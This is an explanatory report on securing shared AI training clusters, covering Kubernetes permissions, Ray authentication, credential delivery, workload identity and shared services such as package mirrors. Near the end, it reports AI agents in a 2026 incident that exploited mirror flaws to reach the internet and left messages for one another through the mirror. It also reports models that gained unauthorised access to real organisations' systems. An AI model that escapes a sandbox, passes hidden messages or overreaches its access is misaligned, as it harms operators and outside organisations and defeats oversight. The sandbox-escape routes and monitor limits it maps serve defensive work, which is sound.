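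That attack requires control of a node. *EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for excess permissions that an attacker could exploit with control of a single pod, which is what a malicious package or a misbehaving agent would start with.

| Study | Sample | What the attacker starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 153 projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) | One node | 51 projects (33%) potentially at risk |
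| Gu and colleagues | 108 applications from CNCF projects | One pod | 50 applications (46%) with exploitable excess permissions, in 106 pods |
| Rostamipoor and colleagues | 498 Kubernetes applications | A compromised application or an account with too many permissions | 202 applications (41%) with excess permissions that could expose Secrets |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,268 operators | Permissions in one namespace | Over 14% potentially able to act in other namespaces for the attacker |

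The CNCF is the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and much of the open-source software around it. Its projects appear in more than one of these samples, so the three figures between 33 and 46 per cent are not independent. Most of the results come from automated scans. Gu and colleagues report that 94.6 per cent of their tool's findings were correct. Chen and colleagues' figure of 14 per cent is less certain. It would amount to more than 300 operators, but developers had confirmed only seven flaws when the paper was submitted.

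None of the studies sampled training clusters, but some of the software they examined is the kind used in such clusters. The projects that Yang and colleagues found at risk include Fluid, which manages datasets for jobs on Kubernetes. Its developers fixed the problem. The study also found add-ons with excess permissions in the Kubernetes services of four large cloud companies: three of 14 at Google, three of 13 at Amazon, two of seven at Microsoft and nine of 13 at Alibaba. All four companies confirmed the findings and promised repairs. The counts are also three years old, so they are better evidence of how easily the problem arises than of how common it is now.

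By the time of publication, ten of the 51 open-source projects had fixed their code, 22 had confirmed the report but not finished a fix, and 19 had not replied.

A flaw in a controller's code also gives an attacker the controller's permissions. Rostamipoor and colleagues cite the ingress-nginx controller, which more than 40 per cent of clusters use to handle incoming web traffic. Under certain conditions, a recent flaw let an attacker with network access but no account run code in the controller, which could by default read every Secret in the cluster. An over-privileged connector was also among the faults in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

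Products that manage several clusters concentrate power further. Run:ai's access rules work across clusters, and the product automatically maps its own roles to Kubernetes roles. This saves administrators from setting up each cluster by hand, but a Run:ai administrator's account may have much wider access than an administrator's account in a single cluster. Run:ai can also copy Secrets between namespaces. NVIDIA advises limiting this to essential cases, because anyone who can start a pod in a namespace can access the Secrets copied there.

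### Ray and the network it expects

Ray lets a Python program use a group of machines or pods as if they were one computer. The group is called a Ray cluster, although it may be only a few pods inside a much larger Kubernetes cluster. Developers submit programs to the Ray cluster through a job service or a web dashboard, and Ray runs them on its machines or pods.

Ray's designers assumed that everyone who could reach it was trusted. Ray's *Security* page tells operators to run it in a controlled network, give it only trusted code, and enforce any isolation from outside. Ray can run several jobs in one cluster but does not isolate them from one another. It also has no access controls between developers who share a cluster, so teams whose work must stay separate need separate clusters.

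Many operators evidently left their clusters open to the internet. Cyber Security News' *New ShadowRay Attack Exploit Ray AI-Framework Vulnerability to Attack AI Systems* reports that in March 2024 the security company Oligo discovered the first campaign against these clusters, and called it ShadowRay. The attackers used the job service to run their own programs, as any developer could. TechTarget reported a warning that past commands on such a cluster could also help intruders learn secrets from production systems.

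The second campaign exploited the same opening. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that Oligo's researchers discovered the campaign in early November 2025, and that the attackers were turning Ray clusters into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Cyber Security News adds that the attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The press reports rely on Oligo's findings, so they are not independent evidence.

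In November 2023, before Oligo discovered either campaign, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the missing authentication was a flaw. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* argues that Ray's security boundary lies outside the Ray cluster. The dashboard is designed to run any code for anyone who can send it a request, so a bug that lets such a person run code gives them nothing new. Anyscale therefore did not treat the lack of authentication as a bug, though it fixed a related one in the dashboard.

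The argument is correct if operators keep untrusted people out. But Oligo's two discoveries, 20 months apart, suggest that many did not, even after wide publicity. The outer boundary also does not protect against a job that is already inside it. On a shared training cluster, another tenant's pod or an agent in a sandbox might be able to reach a colleague's Ray dashboard without an internet connection.

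NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the flaw as disputed and includes the vendor's position. Ray 2.52 then added token authentication but left it off by default, so upgrading alone would have left a cluster as open as before. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that VulnCheck, a security company, had a separate entry for that default, which the organisers of the catalogue rejected on the basis of the vendor's security model.

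Ray has since moved towards requiring the token. According to its documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters, including those with many machines. From version 2.61, a machine without the token cannot join unless the operator has turned authentication off throughout the cluster.

Ray's token is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who has it. Every machine and user in a cluster shares the same token, which stays valid for as long as the cluster runs. The token blocks outsiders, but it can't be used to tell one user from another, and removing one person's access means restarting the cluster with a new token.

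On Kubernetes, the KubeRay operator generates Ray's authentication token and stores it in a Secret, according to Ray's guide. Anyone who can create a pod in the same namespace can therefore mount the Secret and take control of the Ray cluster. KubeRay also passes the token to its pods as an environment variable, although Ray generally advises keeping it in a file because other code can read environment variables.

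On a shared cluster, it is better to control access to Ray through Kubernetes RBAC, which Ray has supported since version 2.55. An administrator can then remove one person's access without changing everyone's token. However, this does not separate two jobs in the same Ray cluster. Some vendors have also taken on security work that Anyscale left to operators. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of its AI platform that restricts the network around every Ray cluster by default.

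### Comparing the remedies

Pod security rules are the easiest place to start. Kubernetes has three built-in levels (privileged, baseline and restricted), and an administrator can set one for each namespace. The baseline level blocks privileged containers and the mounting of directories from the node. The restricted level also requires programs to run without root. Most training programs don't need the forbidden settings, though jobs that use special hardware sometimes do.

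These levels would not have protected the password in the researcher's namespace, because they don't limit which Secrets a pod mounts or which service account it names. The simplest solution is to move the publishing account and its Secrets to a namespace where researchers can't start pods. Where that is impractical, a site could write its own admission rules or use a system like Rostamipoor and colleagues' KubeKeeper, which encrypts each Secret and gives the key only to pods on an approved list. In its developers' own tests, KubeKeeper covered all the excess permissions they had identified in the 498 applications and did not slow the applications down. It gives no protection if an attacker controls the API server.

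Administrators can also remove permissions from the roles, starting with any role that contains a wildcard, a symbol that means "every action" or "every type of object". Clusternet, a tool for managing several clusters, had a role with both, and its developers removed it after Yang and colleagues reported it. An application may crash if it loses a permission it needs, so maintainers have to read its code carefully first. Giving each component its own service account also helps, but takes more work to maintain. Some controllers need access to the whole cluster, so better roles reduce the problem without eliminating it.

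A separate Kubernetes cluster for each tenant isolates tenants better, provided that each cluster has its own nodes and network. A Kubernetes operator that is misused in one cluster then has no permissions in another, and tenants share no API server that could be attacked. Separate clusters are also harder to run. Ten tenants need ten control planes, so an urgent KubeRay fix must be installed ten times, and one tenant's idle GPUs are harder to lend to another. If staff manage all ten clusters through one product with one set of administrator accounts, an attacker who steals such an account can still reach everything.

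Google's Binary Authorization for Borg controls which code may run under a given identity. Borg is Google's internal system for starting jobs, and Kubernetes grew out of Google's experience with it. Before Borg starts a job, it checks the program against the policy for the job's service. A typical policy requires that a second engineer reviewed the source code and that a trusted build system built the program from it. Some policies only raise an alert, and staff can override the check in an emergency.

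If the researcher's cluster had such a check, she could still start a job that named the publishing account, but only the reviewed publishing program would run under it. The same limit would apply to anyone who stole her credentials. The check would not suit the fine-tuning job, because research code may change many times a day, and code that an agent has just written can't have passed a review. It seems most useful for the few service accounts that can read final weights or publish models. Even for those accounts, the policy has to cover scripts as well as programs, because the check achieves very little if it approves a general Python interpreter that then loads an unreviewed script from shared storage.

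### Isambard-AI's Kubernetes clusters beside Slurm

Watson and colleagues tested some of these measures on Isambard-AI, the British national cluster. They used a Slurm reservation to prevent ordinary jobs from starting on a group of nodes, then installed Kubernetes on those nodes. They tried using it for FRIDGE, an environment for sensitive medical data, and for hosting models for users from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

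FRIDGE's design gives each tenant two Kubernetes clusters. An access cluster stores approved container images and passes on requests, and an isolated cluster with no direct public connection runs the computation. The institution that owns the data controls users and jobs, and Isambard-AI's staff provide the machines.

AISI's users wanted a model that stays available to many people in a strong sandbox. The team used KubeRay to run a language model with 405 billion parameters across two nodes. Each such service needed a label to get its own private channel on the cluster's fast network, but KubeRay creates some of the objects itself and did not add the label. The team added an admission rule that applies the label automatically, so the isolation no longer depends on a user or controller requesting it.

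In what they call a preliminary penetration test, the researchers gave a third container the network identifiers of two others and tried to listen to their traffic. The connection failed, as intended. Running under Kubernetes added about 0.9 microseconds to each small message, compared with 2.2 microseconds for a job started by Slurm. The isolation itself added no meaningful delay, and large messages still reached full speed.

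Pods that use the fast network must mount some of the node's own software libraries, so the team had to set the namespace to the privileged level. A user who could create pods freely in that namespace might request almost complete access to the node. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this undermines the isolation. The team also ran the language model on the FRIDGE cluster, so this trial did not test running the two uses on separate clusters. They don't yet consider the system ready for production. For the next version, they suggest narrower admission rules and a purpose-built driver that would supply the libraries automatically.

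## Credentials and service accounts: how a job proves its identity

User numbers and Kubernetes service accounts control what a job may do inside its cluster, but the researcher's pretraining run also depends on services outside it. Suppose her training data are in one cloud storage *bucket*, a named container for files, and her checkpoints go to another. The storage service has no record of her Slurm account, so every request from the 64 nodes must include a credential that the service can check.

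### How a credential reaches a job

Other people's programs may be running on the same nodes, and how much they can see depends on how the credential gets there.

| Method | How it works | Who else on the node can read or use the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The job starts with the secret among its settings | Root, other programs under the same account, and every program the job starts |
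| Mounted file | The job reads the secret from a file | Root and anyone the file's permissions admit; on shared storage this may include users on other nodes |
| Cloud metadata service | The job requests a temporary token from a fixed local network address | Any program that can reach the address, unless the operator blocks it or separates the pods' identities |
| Projected token | Kubernetes writes a short-lived token to a file in the pod and renews it | Root and any program in the pod that can open the file |
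| Forwarded user login | The user's SSH login or Kerberos ticket (a temporary credential from a login server) follows her to the node | Root and other programs under her account |

Someone with root on the node can read a job's credential whichever method the site uses to deliver it. The methods differ more in how easily a credential leaks by accident. Environment variables are probably the worst, because crash reports and debugging logs often print them. Slurm also copies the user's whole environment into a batch job by default, including any key the user set on the login node for another purpose.

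When a researcher logs in with SSH agent forwarding, her private key stays on her laptop, so an intruder on the node can use it only while her connection is open. A Kerberos ticket is usually a file on the node that an intruder can copy and use until it expires.

The metadata service often identifies the machine rather than the program making the request. If pods from several tenants share a node, they may all be able to get the same token. Misuse is also hard to spot. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai (2026) found that legitimate and attacker-controlled programs on Microsoft's Kubernetes service send identical-looking requests to the metadata service. In the intrusion they reconstructed, a malicious package arrived in a pod that was serving a model, and the pod's identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later.

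They report that one such pod can hold a token for the cluster, credentials for model repositories and build systems, and an identity for the cloud account. They also found that 51 per cent of the program identities they observed in production were completely inactive. Deleting those should be among the easiest improvements a site can make, though somebody must first check that no rarely run job needs them.

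### What makes a stolen credential valuable

A credential's *scope* is the set of things it permits, such as reading one bucket. Its *lifetime* is how long it works. These two are usually the easiest to change.

*Binding* ties a credential to one job or machine. A bearer token, such as Ray's, isn't bound. With a bound token, the caller must also prove it holds a private key that stays with the job. NIST says one standard for this, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), can defeat many kinds of token theft. DPoP doesn't stop an attacker who can run code inside the job, because that code may be able to use the key too. NIST also recommends tokens that name their *audience*, the service that should accept them, so that the storage service rejects a token meant for the image registry.

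Some credentials can be used to create others. For example, if an account has permission to create keys for other accounts, a thief who steals its one-hour token can create a permanent key before the token expires, so the token's short lifetime gives little protection.

As an invented illustration, suppose we measure a token's exposure in bucket-hours, the number of storage buckets it opens multiplied by the hours it works. A one-year token for 200 buckets exposes 200 × 8,760 = 1,752,000 bucket-hours, while a one-hour token for a researcher's two buckets exposes 2. These are upper limits, since a thief who gets the one-year token in its last month has only a month to use it.

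This measures exposure, not the probability of theft, which may be the same for a short-lived token as for a long-lived one. It also counts every hour equally, although a thief might copy everything of value in the first hour. A narrow scope therefore protects better than a short lifetime against a quick theft. A short lifetime helps most when someone finds the credential later, for example in an old log or a forgotten backup.

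### Replacing a token and replacing a signing key

If the researcher's one-hour token leaks, her team has to cancel it and find out what the thief did with it. Cancelling it may be hard because many services check a token's signature themselves and never contact the issuer. The token then works until it expires, unless those services also check a list of cancelled tokens. It may be simplest to wait for a one-hour token to expire, but a one-year token would stay usable for too long.

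A leaked signing key is much worse than a leaked token, because the thief can make new tokens for any identity the issuer serves, with any expiry date the services will accept. Cancelling known tokens doesn't prevent this. The site has to create a new key, enable every service to check its signatures, make them all reject the old key, and reissue every token that the old key signed. Forged tokens don't appear in the issuer's log, so staff must look for them by comparing that log with the records of the services that accepted tokens. On a cluster that uses MUNGE, every node holds a signing key of this kind.

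*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is NIST's draft guidance on these problems. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026), a developer's comparison of the draft with the open-source identity server Keycloak, highlights the draft's suggestions to rotate signing keys automatically and provide a way to revoke specific tokens. Rotation limits how long a stolen key works and tests the replacement procedure before staff need it in an emergency.

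### When many jobs share one credential

Suppose 40 jobs from five projects all use the same storage key because setting up one key was easier than setting up 40. If one of the jobs deletes a checkpoint, the storage log records the shared account, so it can't show which job, or even which project, was responsible.

When 40 jobs share one key, the team can't revoke a suspicious job's access without stopping the other 39. Staff may hesitate to do that on a weak suspicion, which gives an intruder more time. The key must also permit everything that any of the 40 jobs needs. Because a training job needs permission to replace old checkpoints, an evaluation job that only reads finished models can also delete them.

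OpenAI's jobs shared a credential for a package mirror in the July 2026 incident. Creating and tracking separate credentials by hand takes more work, which is the main reason to automate the process.

### The European supercomputer intrusions of 2020

In May 2020, intruders used stolen SSH logins to get into European research supercomputers. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports nearly a dozen affected centres, with cases in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom.

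Davenport (2026), the mathematician who led the University of Bath's response, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* why the intruders could spread. Experienced users get accounts on as many machines as they can. To avoid typing passwords, they put a public SSH key on each one and keep the matching private key elsewhere, sometimes without a passphrase. An administrator sees only the public key and can't tell whether anything protects the private one. Files in a user's home directory also list the other systems she has connected to and how to reach them.

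Bath's own cluster, Balena, had 400 users. Its staff received a warning late on 11 May and by the next day had found an account that intruders might have used to get in from another centre. They concluded on 13 May that the cluster was compromised, took it offline, and brought it back on 22 May. Everyone who had been active on it between 3 and 15 May had to change their main university password. With the university's first online exams days away, Davenport decided against resetting the passwords of all 25,000 users.

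The intruders gained root access on at least one of the British systems, and in 2026 Davenport still didn't know which flaw they had used. Their motive is also uncertain. INCIBE and the technical press reported cryptocurrency mining, but Davenport and others suspected that the mining was meant to hide their real purpose.

The stolen keys were valuable because they generally had no expiry date, worked from any machine that could reach the login node, and gave access to everything their owners could use. Replacing keys was disruptive. Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER, went offline, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that its operators had to replace all passwords and SSH keys. The Flemish Supercomputer Centre (VSC) removed every SSH key uploaded before 20 May 2020 as a precaution, although its checks had found nothing abnormal, according to its *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020).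 Running jobs continued, but no user could log in again without uploading a new key.

Isambard-AI's login system avoids most of these weaknesses. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A user logs in through her university, and a central service checks which projects she belongs to. A certificate authority then issues a certificate, a signed statement that links her public key to her identity and expires automatically after a limited time. She has a separate Linux account for each project, so a program running under one account can't open another project's files unless somebody shares them.

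Staff can also end a suspect's connection at the gateway without disconnecting anyone else, and people outside the Isambard team can do this if the team is unavailable. The designers found the many separate zones confusing and expect difficulties as the service grows. Their paper reports a successful workshop with 45 trainees, which is evidence that people can use the system but didn't test it against an attacker.

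### Giving each job its own identity

Certificates like these suit a person who can log in again each morning, but the researcher's job may restart at night, when nobody is there to log in. The usual alternative to a stored key is *workload identity*, in which the platform confirms which job is requesting access. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is the main software that implements it. *AIP* (2026) reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production.

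*Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) and *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describe the main steps, which for the researcher's job would be these:

1. An administrator writes a rule that links an identity, such as "pretraining job of project A", to features the platform can check. These might be a Kubernetes service account and a particular container image.
2. SPIRE's node program proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is running on. It can use the cloud provider's records or a security chip in the machine. This is *node attestation*.
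3. The job asks the node program for an identity, without presenting any secret. The node program asks the operating system, Kubernetes or the container software which process made the request and how it was started. This is *workload attestation*.
4. If the answers match the rule, the server signs a short-lived certificate or token for the job.
5. The job presents this to an access service, which checks the signature and returns a one-hour token for the two buckets.

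Cloud providers can also act as the issuer. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* explains how a virtual machine at Google can obtain a Google-signed token that identifies it. The machine can then exchange that token with Microsoft's identity service for access to Microsoft's cloud. This arrangement, called *federation*, means nobody has to store a Microsoft key on the Google machine. The administrator should name one exact identity and audience in the exchange rule, because a looser rule could admit other people's machines.

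Attestation shows where a program came from, not whether it is safe, so a malicious package in a job still gets the job's identity. If an attestation rule checks only the service account, anyone who can start a pod under that account also gets the identity. Checking the container image as well is more secure, but someone then has to update the rule whenever the researcher changes her software. On Slurm, all of a researcher's jobs have the same user ID, so a site may have to write its own check to tell them apart.

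SPIRE also adds infrastructure to maintain. *AIP*, which proposes a competing system for AI agents, objects that SPIRE needs dedicated servers and takes too long to issue certificates for short-lived agents. The delay hardly matters to a pretraining job, but it could on a platform like DeepSeek's, which handles three million sandboxes a day, or about 35 a second on average. Many sandboxes need no outside access, though, and the safest choice is to give those no credential.

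### Renewal during runs that last for weeks

A three-week run with one-hour tokens needs at least 504 of them. Some programs read a credential only once, at startup. Such a program would run normally for an hour, then fail the next time it tried to save a checkpoint. The team should therefore test renewal on a small job that runs past the expiry of its first token. Renewing each token halfway through its life leaves time to try again if the issuer is briefly unavailable.

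Renewal doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside the job, because the attacker can use each new token too. In the earlier illustration, such an attacker could have 504 × 2 = 1,008 bucket-hours of access over the run, about 1/1,700 of what the yearly token exposes. Somebody who copied one unbound token out of the job would have access for at most an hour, or 2 bucket-hours. If staff suspect an intrusion, they can tell the issuer to stop renewing that job's access without affecting other jobs.

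A simpler choice is to issue a token that lasts as long as the scheduler lets a job run. On Meta's clusters that was seven days, so a token for two buckets, if leaked, could expose both for up to seven days. This seems acceptable for reading public data, but less so for writing checkpoints of a valuable model.

The issuer becomes a new single point of failure. If it stops working, running jobs continue until their credentials expire and then lose access, which could happen across the cluster within an hour. Longer credential lifetimes give staff more time for repairs, but they also let a thief use a stolen credential for longer. Running several copies of the issuer, which SPIRE supports, helps with breakdowns.

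Running copies of the issuer doesn't help if an attacker gets its signing key. A site can keep the key in a hardware device that signs without revealing it, and use a separate issuer for each cluster. Isambard-AI runs its login issuer in a public cloud, apart from the supercomputer. Its designers planned for about 20 administrators, who log in with hardware keys, and none of them controls every service. One closely guarded key is still less risky than hundreds of stored ones, and unlike MUNGE's key, it isn't on the nodes.

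### Default roles in cloud AI services

SPIFFE establishes a job's identity and leaves its permissions to other systems. In cloud services, those permissions usually come from a *role*, a named set of permissions that an administrator attaches to an identity. Providers often create a default role during set-up so that everything works immediately, and security companies have repeatedly found that these roles grant too much access.

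Unit 42's *Double Agents* examines Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed a test agent there. The service identity that Google supplied by default could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download restricted container images belonging to Google. Its tokens also listed Gmail, Calendar and Drive among the services they could address, but the identity lacked the separate permissions needed to open that data.

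Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, as SecurityWeek also reported. Google confirmed that the default identity could not alter the images other customers rely on, and it later changed the deployment process that Unit 42 had used. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* warns more generally that predefined roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs.

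Another security company, XM Cyber, found that an identity meant only to view a Ray cluster on Vertex AI could gain root on the cluster, and from there read and change data in the customer's storage.

Amazon's equivalent platform is SageMaker. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reports that the default roles for SageMaker and several other Amazon services granted overly broad permissions, such as full access to S3, Amazon's storage service. Ray also automatically created a role with full S3 access, according to The Hacker News' *AWS Default IAM Roles* (2025). With such a role, the researcher's job could open every bucket in the company's account instead of just two.

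Palo Alto Networks also looked at SageMaker's Quick Setup, which creates roles for each working area and user profile to keep them separate. But the default role includes a policy that grants access to Amazon's data-processing and program-running services. The company recommends limiting each role to the permissions its jobs use and reviewing the policies regularly.

Amazon narrowed its default roles in response to Aqua, according to SecurityBuzz's *AWS Defaults Could Lead to Service Takeover*. Narrower defaults are a better remedy than a warning in the documentation because they also protect customers who never read it. An organisation that set up its account before the change should still check its roles, as some may have kept the old permissions. The companies that reported these findings sell cloud security and tested the defaults themselves, so the findings show what the roles allowed,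 not how often anyone abused them.

### Agents that inherit a person's login

Li and colleagues point out that an agent inherits its user's access, including her Kerberos tickets, SSH keys and right to submit jobs. The logs record the agent's actions under her name. This is another case of the shared-credential problem, in which a person and a program use the same credentials.

A separate identity for each agent would help. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a service that gives each agent its own SPIFFE identity, with a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Access tokens for Google's cloud are bound to that certificate, and developers can't create long-lived keys for the agent. When an agent acts for a person, the log records both identities. In some configurations, a gateway adds the person's credentials to outgoing requests so the agent never sees them.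 The service covers only a few of Google's products, and this description comes from Google itself.

Standards that would work across companies are less mature. *AIP* describes four drafts on agent identity published in early 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The authorization section of one still read "TODO Security". Another links an agent's identity to its owner's, but doesn't cover cases where one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third.

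An agent with a narrow identity can still misuse the access it properly has. Li and colleagues therefore propose to attest the agent's behaviour as well. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a signed profile that lists the files, network destinations and tools it may use and how much data it may move. The profile is valid for only one Slurm job. A monitor on the node records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends a signed summary to a central checker every second. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

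In tests on one machine with 256 processor cores, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three runs of each, typically within about half a second. It raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. Results for larger numbers of agents come from controlled simulations. In these, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when an optional list of known attack patterns was off, and a profile that restricted only file paths caught none of them.

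These results are promising, but they come from a very small test in which the same team wrote the attacks and the defence. The central checker used about 0.04 per cent of the processor's time, but monitoring slowed file reading by 28 per cent in a deliberately extreme test. The slowdown would need to be measured separately for a training job that reads data constantly. AEGIS also relies on an uncompromised operating system kernel, so an attacker with root on the node could defeat it. It reacts only after an agent has broken a rule, and in the tests the agents typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected the violation. That is a tiny fraction of a model's weights, but enough for a password or a short private key.

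## Package mirrors, image registries and other services that all jobs share

Many jobs don't need to contact anything outside the cluster, and the safest network rule for them blocks all internet access. They still need software and data. For example, a researcher might evaluate a coding model in a sandbox without internet access. The sandbox starts from a container image, and some test problems need Python packages that the image doesn't contain. The job reads the problems from a dataset store and gets the model from a *model registry*, which lists models and their versions. It sends its scores to an *experiment tracker*, which records the settings and results of each run, and the researcher studies them in a notebook on the cluster's notebook server.

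The cluster supplies all of this through internal services that jobs share. Some of these services can connect to places that the network rules block jobs from reaching, so a job's requests and data may get there through a service.

### How a mirror supplies a job without internet access

A full mirror copies a public package collection on a schedule, whether or not any job has requested the packages. A *pull-through cache* starts empty. When a job requests a package that the cache does not have, the cache downloads it from the public collection, stores a copy and passes the package to the job. Later requests for the same version get the stored copy. Image registries can work the same way. People use "mirror" for both designs, so administrators should check whether theirs fetches on demand.

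Both designs reduce outside traffic. If 1,000 sandboxes need the same 50-megabyte package, the cluster downloads 50 megabytes instead of 50 gigabytes. Jobs can also keep installing stored packages while the public collection is unavailable. OpenAI gives similar reasons for its mirrors in its technical report on the July 2026 incident. The company wanted its agents to have a usable computer on which they could install packages without contacting public registries directly. Some jobs could also use a web cache, which let them read internet pages under central controls.

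Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that giving sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". That seems right when staff know in advance which packages a task needs, because they can put them in the image. Doing without the proxy is harder for thousands of programming tasks whose requirements nobody has listed.

### Fetching at a job's request

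A job normally names a package, and the cache determines where to get it. If the job can also influence the address, the cache may contact a destination that the job is not allowed to reach. The cache is then a confused deputy, like the Kubernetes operators that could fetch other tenants' Secrets, but here the job gains network access instead of Secrets.

*Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) is a flaw that lets a user make a server send requests to destinations its operator did not intend. Firewalls apply the server's network permissions to these requests, because the server sends them. The destination might be on the internet or an internal system, such as the control plane or the metadata service that issues cloud tokens. In the July 2026 incident, agents reached the internet through flaws in OpenAI's package mirror.

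When a shared service fetches from a source it shouldn't, the usual cause is a feature that accepts an address from the user and checks it too loosely. The service should accept only package names from users and fetch only from a fixed list of sources. A firewall outside the service should enforce the same list, so that the restriction still holds if the service has a bug.

Even a cache with no such flaw sends some information out, because the names that jobs request reach the outside source. A job could leak a password this way, but leaking a model would be very slow.

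### Storing what other jobs will read

If a malicious package in one job can write to the image registry, it can replace an image that several teams use. When another team's job starts from the altered image, the first job controls the second job's software, even if the two run on separate networks and never exchange messages.

*Cache integrity* means that each stored file is the correct one for its name. A service can lose it if a job is allowed to overwrite shared files, if the service stores a bad copy from outside, or if it answers one request with the response to another. The damage outlasts the job that caused it, because every later job that requests the file gets the bad copy until someone deletes it. Staff then have to find every job that used the copy.

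Storage can also help data leave the cluster. If a job without internet access writes data to a shared service, a job with internet access can read it and send it outside. The agents in OpenAI's incident used the mirror to leave messages for one another. An experiment tracker is harder to protect than a mirror, because jobs have to write to it. The best a site can do may be to let each job add to its own record and hide the record from other tenants.

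### Holding stronger credentials than the users

A job may be able to read only one image, but the image registry's own account can usually read and replace all of them. A package mirror may hold passwords for private package collections, and a notebook server may be able to start jobs as any of its users. Someone who takes over one of these services gets its access, however narrow each job's credential is.

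Splitting the service into two parts reduces the danger. The part that answers jobs can use an account that can only read files, while a separate program that accepts no connections from jobs adds new files. This setup requires more maintenance, but researchers should hardly notice the difference.

### IBM's tests of training services

Hawkins's team at IBM, X-Force Red, has studied several of these services. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson examined the platforms companies use to develop, train and deploy models. According to *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of the field, they showed that an attacker with valid credentials could steal models and training data from Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and a platform called BigML. The attacker could also tamper with training data and reach connected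 data stores.

Hawkins presented a second round of research in 2025, which followed the connections between notebooks, code repositories, training machines, model storage and registries. It used Azure Machine Learning, Amazon's SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker with a model registry. The table lists the main tests and Hawkins's related advice.

| Component | What the testers started with | What they obtained | Advice |
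|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook on Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's login | A readable password for MLflow, and through it the models in the registry | Keep passwords in a secret manager and restrict the addresses that can connect |
| Code repository that feeds SageMaker | An access token from a file share | Control of a training machine after it ran code they had changed | Give tokens expiry dates |
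| SageMaker notebook machine | Full access to SageMaker | Root on the machine | Limit who may use each machine, and shut down or delete idle ones |
| SageMaker model registry | Read-only access to SageMaker and its storage | Copies of the registered models | Restrict access to the storage and delete old files |
| Stored SageMaker models | Write access to storage, but read-only access to SageMaker | A replacement model that runs their code when someone deploys it | Check model files for tampering |

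The last test shows how a registry can fail to protect its contents. The testers couldn't change anything in SageMaker, but they could change the files it pointed to, because the storage service had separate permissions. An administrator who reviewed only the SageMaker roles would have thought the models were safe. The models also used Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens the file. Formats that contain only numbers and their labels remove this danger, though someone could still substitute a model that behaves differently.

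Hawkins also recommends treating people who train models as highly privileged users, like database administrators. They would use separate accounts for training systems and give a second proof of identity at login. This is inconvenient for researchers who move between their laptops and the cluster all day.

All these tests began with working credentials, but the services' software can also have flaws. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* reports more than 20 that the company disclosed to makers of machine-learning software. JFrog sells products in this field, so it has an interest in such findings. Its own Artifactory, the software behind the mirror in OpenAI's incident, has also had serious flaws.

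### "No direct internet" and "no route to the internet"

A firewall rule that blocks outside connections stops a job from contacting the internet directly, but the job may still be able to send requests or data out through a chain of other systems. OpenAI's jobs had no direct internet access, but the company concluded that this restriction "proved insufficient" because jobs could reach and exploit shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links that might lead outside.

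Suppose the evaluation job may connect to four services and nothing else:

| Service | What the job may do | Where the service may connect |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Request packages | Any address on the internet |
| Image registry | Read images | The package mirror |
| Dataset store | Read one dataset | Nowhere |
| Experiment tracker | Write scores | Nowhere |

The job may be able to reach the outside through the mirror, either directly or through the registry, which gets missing images from the mirror. If staff block the job's connection to the mirror, the job can no longer install packages, but the route through the registry stays open. If they remove the mirror's outside access, both routes close.

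The tracker has no outside connections. But if a web-browsing agent in another project can read the job's scores, it can send them outside the cluster, along with anything else the job wrote to the tracker. A diagram of network connections would not show this route.

Some of these routes may not work in practice, since each service would have to pass on the request. But an undiscovered flaw could make them work, so it is safer to count every permitted connection as a possible route.

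Cluster staff can start by listing where each service may connect, who can read from or write to it, and which credentials it holds. They then follow the connections outwards from a job until they find nothing new. Working backwards from the internet gateways also helps, as it may reveal forgotten services.

The list describes the intended set-up, so staff should also test the real one. They can set up their own web server outside the cluster and have a test job with ordinary permissions try to fetch a file from it, directly and through each service. Any request that reaches the server reveals a route. To test storage, one tenant's job can leave a harmless marker and another tenant's job can look for it. These tests can prove that a route exists, but a clean result applies only to the paths tested.

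The need for such checks became clear when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which a model accessed the internet from, or while working with, an outside partner's test environment, and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models hadn't needed to break out, because somebody had left internet access open by mistake.

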